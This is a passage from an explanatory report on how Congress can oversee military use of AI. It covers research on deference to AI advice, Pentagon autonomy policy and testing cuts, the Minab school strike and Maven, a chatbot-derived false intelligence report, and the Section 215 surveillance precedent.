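Holbrook, Holman, Clingo and colleagues (2024) studied something closer to a targeting decision in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants in a simulated drone operation saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then classified an unmarked image as one or the other and decided whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision about two-thirds of the time, and their accuracy fell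 from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

Military training may not stop AI advice from influencing decisions about the use of force. In *Influence of AI Behavior on Human Moral Decisions, Agency, and Responsibility* (Salatino, Prével, Caspar and colleagues, 2025), cadets played drone operators who weighed killing enemies against harming civilians. They worked without AI, with a system that favoured attacking, and with a cautious one. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible when either system advised them.

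Experienced people doing familiar work seem to resist bad advice better. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to assess tissue samples with AI help. Wrong advice led the experts to reverse 7% of their initially correct judgments. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. The 7% is not directly comparable with the drone figures, because the experts often received good advice. Still, it suggests that agencies should measure deference among their own staff rather than rely on figures from students or volunteers.

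Deference to software has already led to deaths in war. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later noted that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust its software. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, said more generally at the September 2026 hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control."

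### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon's main rule on human judgment in the use of weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected. The directive's glossary defines both types, but the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, noted that the 2023 revision again did not explain the "appropriate levels" standard.

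The Pentagon has a reason for the vagueness. A 2018 government paper called "appropriate" a "flexible term" because the right amount of judgment varies between weapons and situations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, while planners can study a building for days. Human judgment can also consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually. A commander who sends a drone to destroy any tank in a certain valley for the next hour might therefore comply without seeing the targets.

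Overseers therefore have no minimum standard to check against. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported on Lavender, a program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Citing six anonymous intelligence officers, it reported that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, although they knew the program was wrong about 10% of the time. Israel's military replied that Lavender was only a database and that analysts made their own checks. If a congressional committee found 20-second approvals in American logs, officials could call them appropriate to the operation, and the committee could not use the directive to show otherwise.

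The directive also excludes cyber tools and any system that is not a weapon. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that draw an operator's attention to targets or rank them, but the Pentagon could treat a separate program that ranks targets as an information tool rather than a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the software that links detection to a strike as a weapon system in its own right.

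Where the directive does apply, some of its other requirements are more useful to overseers. Weapons must pass realistic tests, and their makers must retest them after changes. The senior officials who approve autonomous weapons must also review a modified version if its algorithms differ substantially from those they approved. The directive also calls for technology that relevant staff can audit and explain. But officials decide which differences are substantial, and the directive sets no error rate, defining success as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

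When asked about AI, Pentagon officials often say that a human is always in the loop. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, one said that the directive itself keeps a human in the loop. It does not, because it allows weapons that choose their own targets if they pass review. In its targeting doctrine, which it revised in April 2026 but did not publish, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

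The standard may change. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told senators that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He cited enemy capabilities and lessons from the war with Iran. Trump's June order then gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if a new version shortened testing or reduced human judgment. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, told NOTUS he was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he still thought Congress should write the human role into law.

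The directive is a policy, and the law of war applies whether or not a weapon passes the directive's reviews. Attackers must aim only at military targets and take feasible precautions to spare civilians. They must also call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Error rates matter because an officer who knows that a program often mistakes clinics for barracks has more reason to check its suggestions. But no treaty sets a maximum error rate, and an honest mistake is not automatically a crime.

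Other laws require reasons specific to the individual case, which statistics cannot supply. American police, for example, may briefly stop a person on suspicion only if they can point to specific facts. A score of 0.87 is not such a fact, even if people with that score usually turn out to be suspects. An overseer can find this legal problem without examining the model, by checking whether the agency acts on scores alone.

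### The case for software over human judgment

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2018) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that decisions made with software can be easier to scrutinise than decisions made by people, provided that someone keeps the right records. An investigator who suspects that an analyst treats every man in one district as a fighter can only ask the analyst, who may not know. With a program, the investigator can rerun 1,000 stored cases with the district changed and count how many results differ.

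No one can replay a person's judgment under the original conditions either. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match about five years earlier, but told them that the prints came from a notorious false match. Only one of the five gave the same answer. The experiment was tiny, but it illustrates how much a human decision can depend on circumstances that no log records.

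This argument is persuasive for a system whose owner keeps every version, input and decision. It fails if the agency has discarded the old model, and it covers only part of a joint decision, because an engineer can rerun the system's recommendation but not the officer's approval. The Pentagon evidently considers such records practical. Since September 2026 it has required its programmers to record the models, versions and important datasets they use when AI helps to write or test code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, though the rule does not cover the models that suggest targets.

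### The Pentagon's testing office

Most legislators will never run a test, so they rely on testers inside the Pentagon. The main independent body is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress created it in 1983, after M16 rifles had jammed in Vietnam and the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed its tests. The director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. The office also sets standards under Directive 3000.09 for testing autonomous weapons, including after software changes.

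On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. It had 94 people, 82 of them civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). He said an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. The armed services kept their own test teams, but those teams belong to the organisations that want the weapons.

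*Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Remaining staff had more programmes than they could handle, some in fields they did not know. They told the auditors that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. This warning about risk is based largely on interviews with the affected staff, and GAO's summary does not name a weapon that failed because of the cuts.

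A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026), sent jointly with the Democratic congressman Donald Norcross, gives more of GAO's figures on the Pentagon's testing office. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and the number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173. The office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track weapons efforts, and staff feared that the armed services might use the fast-track route to avoid tests. Staff also lost access to central test data for about two months when the Pentagon stopped a contract with the institute that stored it.

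Oversight of secret programmes may suffer most. The office lost some of the secure rooms where its staff can work on classified material, and the law does not explicitly require it to oversee classified programmes outside the largest weapons projects. In its covering letter, GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to require this. Congress had already told the Pentagon, in the 2026 defence authorisation act, to request enough money for the office to do its job. But according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the next budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, while senators were proposing to give it new duties to test AI.

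On 30 July 2026 the office's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports, including DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), which had come out in March. Readers now need a government identity card to see them. The Pentagon said that enemies could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). At her nomination hearing, Henninger had promised to inform the public "to the maximum extent possible".

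The Pentagon's concern is a weak reason to hide reports that anyone could have copied for years, though it is reasonable in principle because many harmless details can add up to a secret. In August, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) found that anyone with the exact web address could still open many of the files, and it republished them. It also pointed to two laws that the removal appears to break, one requiring an unclassified annual report to Congress and the other requiring the Pentagon to post such reports online. Congress should still receive the reports, but outside engineers and journalists, who might have spotted a problem and alerted a legislator, have lost an official source.

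In an October 2026 review, GAO also surveyed officials on 10 of the more than 300 AI projects that the Pentagon was developing, including tools that identify targets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in the field, which is partly reassuring because it means someone had looked for them. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use.

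Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department, and some were at an early stage. But unless someone monitors a system in use, nobody will have the logs and error rates that could make up for the lack of an explanation. The division that teaches staff the responsible AI principles had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and the Pentagon told GAO that it was unlikely to fill the rest. Hegseth argued in January that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". That may be true of some weapons, but a committee can't judge the trade-off without knowing how often the systems fielded faster fail.

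## Investigating a failure: the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. American planners had used the Maven Smart System to prepare their targets, so members of Congress asked whether the software had picked the school and whether a person had checked it. More than nine months later, the Pentagon has not publicly answered.

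Other death tolls are higher. In March, The Public's Radio reported at least 165 deaths and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) at least 175. Iranian state media counted 182 dead, 168 of them children and 14 of them teachers, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 deaths in all, so some reports may have confused the number of children with the total. Even by the lowest count, no other American targeting error this century has killed as many children. In March, Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the region, would not estimate how many civilians the war had killed, according to The Intercept (2026).

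### What outsiders could establish

Researchers with no access to secret records soon worked out what had hit the school. Bellingcat, which investigates using public evidence, identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which only the United States was using in the war. Human Rights Watch (2026) found signs that the weapons were guided and accurate, not stray. The missiles therefore probably hit their intended target, and the mistake was in choosing it.

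Public evidence showed that the building was a school. Satellite images from 2013 show it inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military. By 2016 a fence separated the building from the base, and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. The school also had a website and was active on social media.

In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Minab and in a strike on the town of Lamerd the same day. It concluded that American forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission's report is not binding, but it could support a later case in an international court. "Reasonable grounds"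 is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

Outsiders could establish that an American missile had hit a recognisable school, but not why American officers believed it was a military building. Congress needed the Pentagon's records to find out why.

### Congress asks for the findings

An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Within days, an initial internal review found that American forces were probably responsible. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation under a general from outside Centcom, who was to interview everyone from the planners to the people who launched the missiles.

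On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats sent Hegseth ten questions and asked for answers by 20 March. The letter, published by the Office of Representative Sara Jacobs (2026), asked whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. The senior Democrats on the armed services, intelligence and foreign affairs committees signed it. Forty-six senators also wrote to Hegseth about the strike that month. When reporters asked about AI, Hegseth's office referred them to Centcom, which declined to comment because of the investigation. The investigators were examining whether AI models or data programs had caused the mistake, according to The New York Times (2026).

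The general submitted his findings to Centcom in April. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, Centcom's commander, told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026)). He called it "complex" because, he said, the school was on an active cruise missile base, although the satellite images show that a barrier had separated the two for about ten years. On 24 June Donald Trump said of the strike, "I don't think it was us" (Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026)).

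In July, 25 Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand demanded the complete investigation, an unclassified version for the public, a plan to prevent similar errors and a briefing, all within a week. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, was among them. The letter, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), relies almost entirely on press reports for its account of the investigation. The senators may have known more than they could put in a public letter, but they wrote that Congress had not received the findings. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was "ongoing".

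Three days later, CNN reported that the military had also not done a standard intelligence review. Analysts normally assess a notable strike in three phases. The first two, which check whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target, took place within a week. In the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency usually examines all the available evidence of what happened and how the strike affected the wider operation. Nobody had ordered this third phase by early July, according to *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, a Jerusalem Post article relaying CNN's account.

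CNN's sources disagreed about why the agency had not carried out its review. One said the review could not run alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when the agency's assessment of the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites leaked. The agency's director later lost his job. Either way, Congress cannot obtain a review that nobody has carried out. Centcom also restricted the investigators' interviews to a few officers, even though commanders still launching strikes could have learned from the interviews.

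More than 70 Democrats wrote to Hegseth again on 8 October. That month *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, another Bloomberg article carried by The Straits Times, reported that Hegseth's advisers had told some Pentagon staff they intended to hold the report until after the elections at the earliest, but had not settled the exact timing. The Pentagon again said the investigation was ongoing, although officials involved had described it as all but complete for several months.

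Both chambers have tried to force disclosure through the annual defence bill. A provision by Jacobs in the House Armed Services Committee's version would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. Like many notification duties, this one has a weakness, because the Pentagon decides when the investigation is complete and could keep calling it "ongoing". A fixed calendar date would remove that option. The Senate's draft would also seek to compel release of the Minab report and other investigations of civilian harm. Negotiators were still working on a final text in mid-October.

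By early December, a month after the 3 November elections, there was no sign that the Pentagon had released the report. So far the public demands have come mainly from Democrats, who were in the minority. A committee with a Republican majority did include Jacobs's provision in a bill, but there is no public sign that the majority tried to subpoena the findings. Democrats won the elections and will control the committees from January 2027, so they will have to decide whether to use a stronger tool than a letter.

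Somewhat more has come out about an attack that killed Americans in the same war. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six Army reservists at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The Army has not published its report on that attack either, but in November it briefed at least three of the families, and reporters obtained a redacted copy of nearly 400 pages (CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*). An officer who survived the attack also complained to both armed services committees. The case indicates that the military can prepare a redacted account of a wartime failure. It also fits the idea of a "fire alarm", because the soldiers' families are voters, whereas the families in Minab depend on foreign journalists and advocacy groups to raise their case in Washington.

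### An old entry and ignored warnings

The error began years before the war. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The database still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. According to the July letter, staff reviewed the site several more times in later years without correcting the entry, so connecting the two systems might not have been enough to fix it. Iran's navy, which used the neighbouring base, was not a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea.

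This failure began under the first Trump administration and persisted under Joe Biden's. It predates Maven's central role in planning and Hegseth's staff cuts, though either could have removed a chance to catch it.

Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had warned users to recheck old intelligence, and that senior commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency". The administration had demanded an overwhelming first assault, and American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Analysts did not finish updating the information in time. The senators who wrote in July rejected haste as an excuse because the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

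The Decoder describes another check, called target vetting, in which analysts assess whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Vetting is optional, though a former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it at the start of a new campaign. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it carried out target vetting.

### What Maven did

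According to the Bloomberg investigation, staff fed the school site into Maven with other potential targets after the database had misclassified it, and it came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. There is no public evidence that Maven found the school by itself and proposed bombing it. Much of the work of preparing target lists, which had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, took several minutes with Maven.

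Officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry also blamed the way people used the software. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. Experiments on deference to machine advice make such misplaced trust plausible, but they cannot establish what happened at Minab. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contracts define them.

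In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that its sources blamed people. Reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared old and new satellite images. This conflicts less with Bloomberg's account than the headline suggests. In both accounts, the bad information came from people, but Bloomberg's sources add that reliance on software was one reason nobody caught it.

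Bloomberg's and CNN's accounts seem to conflict on a more important point. If some staff wrongly expected Maven to warn them about old data, the problem was a missing warning or a misunderstanding of what the software checked. If commanders saw warnings and overrode them, the software had worked. Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in a different program or to different people. According to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, platforms of this kind can flag the age of their data and prompt further checks, but users have to configure them. Maven's settings on 28 February would therefore be important evidence.

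Palantir has since added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. It has reportedly caught some anomalies. A committee could ask the Pentagon to run this feature on the original list of first-day targets. The number of other targets it flagged would be more informative than a warning about Minab, which would prove little because the engineers who built the feature knew about that error.

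### The civilian-harm office

In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians whom the military had mistaken for a threat. The Biden administration responded by expanding the Pentagon's work on preventing civilian harm. Its specialists mapped the civilian surroundings of a target, estimated who might be there and suggested less dangerous ways to attack. The programme included a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which federal law requires the Pentagon to operate.

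Hegseth cut the staff of several of these teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team fell from ten to one. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the wider programme had lost or reassigned staff, that funding for its data platform had ended, and that its senior steering committee had stopped meeting. The report did not determine the cause of the strike.

No member of Centcom's civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because officials decided not to involve the team in planning. Its review had become routine but was not mandatory. Ten people dividing 1,000 targets would have had 100 each, giving them a much better chance of noticing the school than one person reviewing them all. But a larger team would have helped only if planners had consulted it.

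### Evidence that would separate the causes

These explanations could all be true, because each describes a different point at which someone could have prevented the strike. Investigators can assess each one by asking whether the missiles would still have hit the school if that failure alone had not happened.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
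| The 2019 note never reached the targeting database | The people who maintained the entry never saw the note | They saw it, or later reviews, and left the entry unchanged |
| Commanders ignored warnings | Someone dismissed a warning about this target to save time | The system gave no warning about this target |
| Staff relied too much on AI | Staff skipped a check because they thought Maven had done it | Staff made the same checks as they would have without Maven |
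| Cuts to civilian-harm staff | The team used to catch similar errors, and planners left it out because it was too small | Planners would have left it out at full strength |

The Pentagon holds most of the records needed to fill in this table, including the investigation report, the interviews, the 2019 note, the history of changes to the database entry, Maven's logs, the approvals for this target and the planning orders. Palantir may be able to supply its contract, its training material and the design of its warnings. It has staff with security clearances at Centcom's headquarters who keep the software running, but they work inside secure military systems, so the company may not be free to hand over the logs.

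The logs should record when each warning appeared, who dismissed it, and how long an officer spent on the target. If 900 of 1,000 targets carried the same warning, staff may have stopped noticing it, and the fault would lie partly in the design. If only 20 did, dismissing the warning on Minab would be much harder to excuse. To rerun the recommendation, a committee would also need the version of Maven used in February, because Palantir has since changed the software.

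AI opacity is a minor obstacle to investigating this strike. An engineer might struggle to explain exactly why Maven ranked the site so highly, but the wrong label of "Revolutionary Guard facility" probably explains much of it. The other reported failures involved a database entry, warnings, a staffing decision and a planning schedule, all of which an investigator could examine using ordinary records. Congress lacks an answer mainly because the Pentagon has withheld those records.

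Even a full report on Minab would explain only one error. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces had hit 13,000 targets by the end of the war's first month. A strike on an empty warehouse because of an outdated entry would not have attracted the same attention, so Congress would need a random sample of strikes to estimate how common such errors were. The Pentagon's yearly report on civilian casualties might provide some of this information. At the September hearing, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the report also state whether AI played a part in each incident, which current law does not specifically require.

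### The Chinese ship and the chatbot records

A second error during the war came much closer to involving a chatbot directly. On 18 September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that an intelligence report had circulated across the military that spring, stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began preparing to intercept the ship.

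An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which relays CNN's account. The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it. One source called the report "entirely false". CNN could not determine what the ship was actually carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

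The second use of AI made the mistake harder to spot. A reader who saw a chatbot's answer might have questioned it, but the final report looked like the reports commanders were used to trusting. A congressional committee reading only that report would have faced the same problem. Officials told CNN that there is no single set of rules for how staff must verify AI-generated information before using it in an operation.

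On 29 October, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, cited the ship and the school in a letter to Trump. According to FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, they asked for a closed briefing by 11 November on how the White House keeps records of staff's chatbot prompts and the replies. They also asked about contracts with suppliers, security safeguards and past incidents. They cited reports that Trump had spent hours in December 2025 talking to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, and had asked it how Venezuelans would react to the capture of Nicolás Maduro.

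Some of the comparisons in this exchange are imprecise. FedScoop describes the ship as misidentified, but CNN reports that the chatbot got the cargo wrong. Raskin and Garcia also raised the possibility that a chatbot's advice had led to the school strike. Anthropic's Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest, according to The New York Times, but it does not directly create targets. No public evidence links its output to the school.

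Raskin and Garcia argued that the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which makes a president's official records public property, covers the exchanges that Trump and his staff have with chatbots. The act would not cover the analyst at Special Operations Command, whose work falls under the rules for federal agencies. The National Archives advises agencies to keep AI inputs and results when staff rely on them for a decision or official business, or add them to an agency system. But each agency decides when a chatbot exchange is more than a personal convenience and becomes an official record.

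The ship report seems to meet the Archives' test, because commanders acted on it. To reconstruct the error, an investigator would need the analyst's prompts, the documents the chatbot retrieved, both of its answers and the model version. If the chatbot was commercial, its supplier might hold the only copy of some of these. If the analyst treated the exchange as a drafting aid and did not save it, Congress might be able to obtain only the false report.

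## Acting on a secret finding

If a committee obtained the chatbot records behind the false report on the Chinese ship, it might conclude that the Pentagon needed stricter rules for checking AI output. It could press officials in private, but forcing a change would usually require the votes of legislators who had not seen the records.

| Power | What it requires | How secrecy weakens it |
|---|---|---|
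| Cut or condition money | Majorities in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto | Most members vote on classified budget lines they have not read |
| Change the law | The same | A sponsor cannot describe the practice that her bill would end |
| Block a nominee | A Senate majority, though one senator can cause delay | Senators cannot explain an objection based on secret facts |
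| Subpoena records or witnesses | Usually a majority of the committee | The committee may be unable to publish what it receives |
| Impeach an official | A House majority, then two-thirds of the Senate to convict | Members have to justify their votes with evidence the public can see |

Congress has sometimes cut off money for a secret operation. In December 1975 the Senate voted 54–22 to stop funding the CIA's covert war in Angola, and the House agreed the next month. The New York Times had exposed the operation days before the Senate vote, so senators could debate it openly. In 2004, by contrast, Jay Rockefeller could say only that his committee had twice tried to cancel a programme he was not free to describe.

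Nominations can work better in secret matters because the president needs the Senate's consent. The Obama administration had long refused to let the intelligence committees read its legal opinions on killing American citizens abroad. It gave way in early 2013, while John Brennan's nomination as CIA director was waiting for the Senate committee's vote. Senators also use confirmation hearings to question nominees in public. In KPBS's *Acting Navy Secretary hearing offers glimpse of military oversight targets*, Senator Mark Kelly cites a sailor's parent when he asks Hung Cao, the nominee, about food shortages on ships in the Middle East. Senators are unlikely to learn a targeting model's error rate from sailors' families.

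### What a legislator may reveal

The Constitution says that members of Congress may not be questioned "in any other Place" for a speech or debate in their chamber. A senator who reads a secret document aloud on the Senate floor therefore cannot be prosecuted for it. In June 1971 Senator Mike Gravel, an Alaska Democrat, read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and put thousands of pages into its record. The Supreme Court held the next year that the Constitution protected Gravel and his aides for what they did at the meeting, but not for arranging to have a private publisher print the papers. In 1979 it ruled that the protection does not cover press releases or newsletters either.

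Each chamber can still punish its own members. Under the 1976 resolution that created the Senate intelligence committee, the ethics committee investigates unauthorised disclosures and can recommend censure, removal from a committee or expulsion, which takes a two-thirds vote. Punishment is rare, and the informal consequences are probably worse, because colleagues and agencies may stop trusting a senator who reveals a secret.

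The same resolution lets the Senate release classified information against the president's wishes:

1. The intelligence committee votes to disclose the information and notifies the president.
2. The president has five days to object personally and in writing, certifying that the harm to the country outweighs the public interest in disclosure.
3. If he objects, the committee can refer the question to the full Senate.
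4. The Senate debates it in closed session and votes on whether to approve the release.

The Senate is not known to have released anything this way. The closest precedent is from November 1975, when Gerald Ford asked Frank Church's committee not to publish its report on CIA assassination plots. The Senate discussed the report in closed session and adjourned without a vote, and the committee then published it. The House has a similar rule, which its intelligence committee used in 2018 to release a memo on the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. Trump wanted the memo published, so the House did not have to overrule him.

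The procedure needs a committee majority, so one or two worried members cannot use it on their own. They can speak on the floor and accept the consequences, or hint at what they know. Legislators who are also retired officers face a further risk. In late 2025 the Pentagon investigated Senator Kelly, a retired Navy captain, for saying in a video that troops can refuse illegal orders. POGO's *Weekly Spotlight* (2025) called this an unconstitutional attempt to punish a senator for an accurate statement. Kelly had revealed no secrets, but the investigation could deter other retired officers from criticising a classified programme.

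### The secret reading of Section 215

The best-documented case of legislators knowing a secret they could not act on concerns phone records. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the 11 September attacks, let the FBI ask the surveillance court for "any tangible things" needed in a terrorism investigation. In 2006 Congress required the government to show reasonable grounds to believe the items were relevant to such an investigation. Someone reading the law would probably have pictured one suspect's hotel bills or phone records.

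In May 2006 the court accepted a much broader reading of the statute. The NSA had been collecting Americans' phone records in bulk since 2001 on George W. Bush's authority, alongside the warrantless wiretapping. The government argued that all the records were relevant because analysts could not find a terrorist's contacts without a complete set to search. The court ordered phone companies to hand over, every day, records of nearly all calls, including local ones. The records showed the numbers, time and length of each call but not its content, and the NSA kept them for five years. The court renewed the orders about every 90 days, but until August 2013 no judge had written an opinion explaining why the statute allowed them.

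Analysts were supposed to search the records only for phone numbers they reasonably suspected of links to terrorism. In 2009 the government told the court that an automatic alert system had been checking new records against 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the NSA had broken the rules so often that this safeguard had never worked properly. The NSA said that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. The system was ordinary software, built years before modern AI, yet the agency had misdescribed it to the only court overseeing it.

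### Warnings without facts

Section 215 was due to expire in 2011. That February the Justice Department sent both intelligence committees a classified document for all members of Congress to read before they voted. It stated that the orders covered "substantially all" of the calls handled by the companies. The Senate committee told every senator that the document was available. The House committee did not tell House members about it, although it had told them about a similar document a year earlier. More than 90 House members were new that year and had missed the earlier one. The committee later said that members could have attended classified briefings.

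Two Democrats on the Senate committee, Ron Wyden of Oregon and Mark Udall of Colorado, tried to warn the public without revealing the secret. On 26 May 2011 Wyden told the Senate that when Americans learned how their government had interpreted the law, they would be "stunned" and "angry". He and Udall had proposed an amendment against secret interpretations of public laws, but withdrew it in return for a promise of hearings. On the day of Wyden's speech, Congress extended Section 215 for four years, by 72 votes to 23 in the Senate and 250 to 153 in the House. In March 2012 the two senators wrote to the attorney general about a "significant gap" between what most Americans thought the law allowed and what the government secretly claimed, but few people outside the intelligence agencies could tell what the senators meant.

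On 12 March 2013 Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper replied, then added, "Not wittingly." The answer was false. Wyden had sent the question a day earlier and afterwards offered Clapper's office a chance to correct the reply, but it did not correct the public record. Clapper could have declined to answer in public, though his defenders argue that Wyden had trapped him because a truthful yes would have revealed classified information. Clapper later apologised, calling his answer "clearly erroneous" and saying that he had been thinking of a different programme. The Justice Department never charged him.

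The committee had been briefed on the subject, and its other members had access to the same facts, but none publicly corrected the false statement he made to them, which the secrecy rules protected.

### Snowden and the 2015 reform

On 5 June 2013, The Guardian published a four-page court order requiring a Verizon subsidiary to hand over all its call records. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked it along with many other files. He later called Clapper's testimony a breaking point, but he had first contacted journalists months before it.

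The publication of the order also made it possible to challenge the programme in court. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had monitored them. After the leak, the American Civil Liberties Union could show that it was a customer of the company named in the order, and it sued. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the programme. The government argued that Congress had approved its secret interpretation by renewing the law. The judges would not infer approval from votes cast without a public debate, when many members may not have known about the interpretation.

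An independent federal privacy board had reached the same conclusion about the statute in January 2014, by three votes to two. It also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In June 2015 Congress banned bulk collection under Section 215, by 338 votes to 88 in the House and 67 to 32 in the Senate. The new law left the records with phone companies and required the government to request those linked to a specific search term. It also required the government to publish important surveillance-court opinions where it could.

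### What the leak changed

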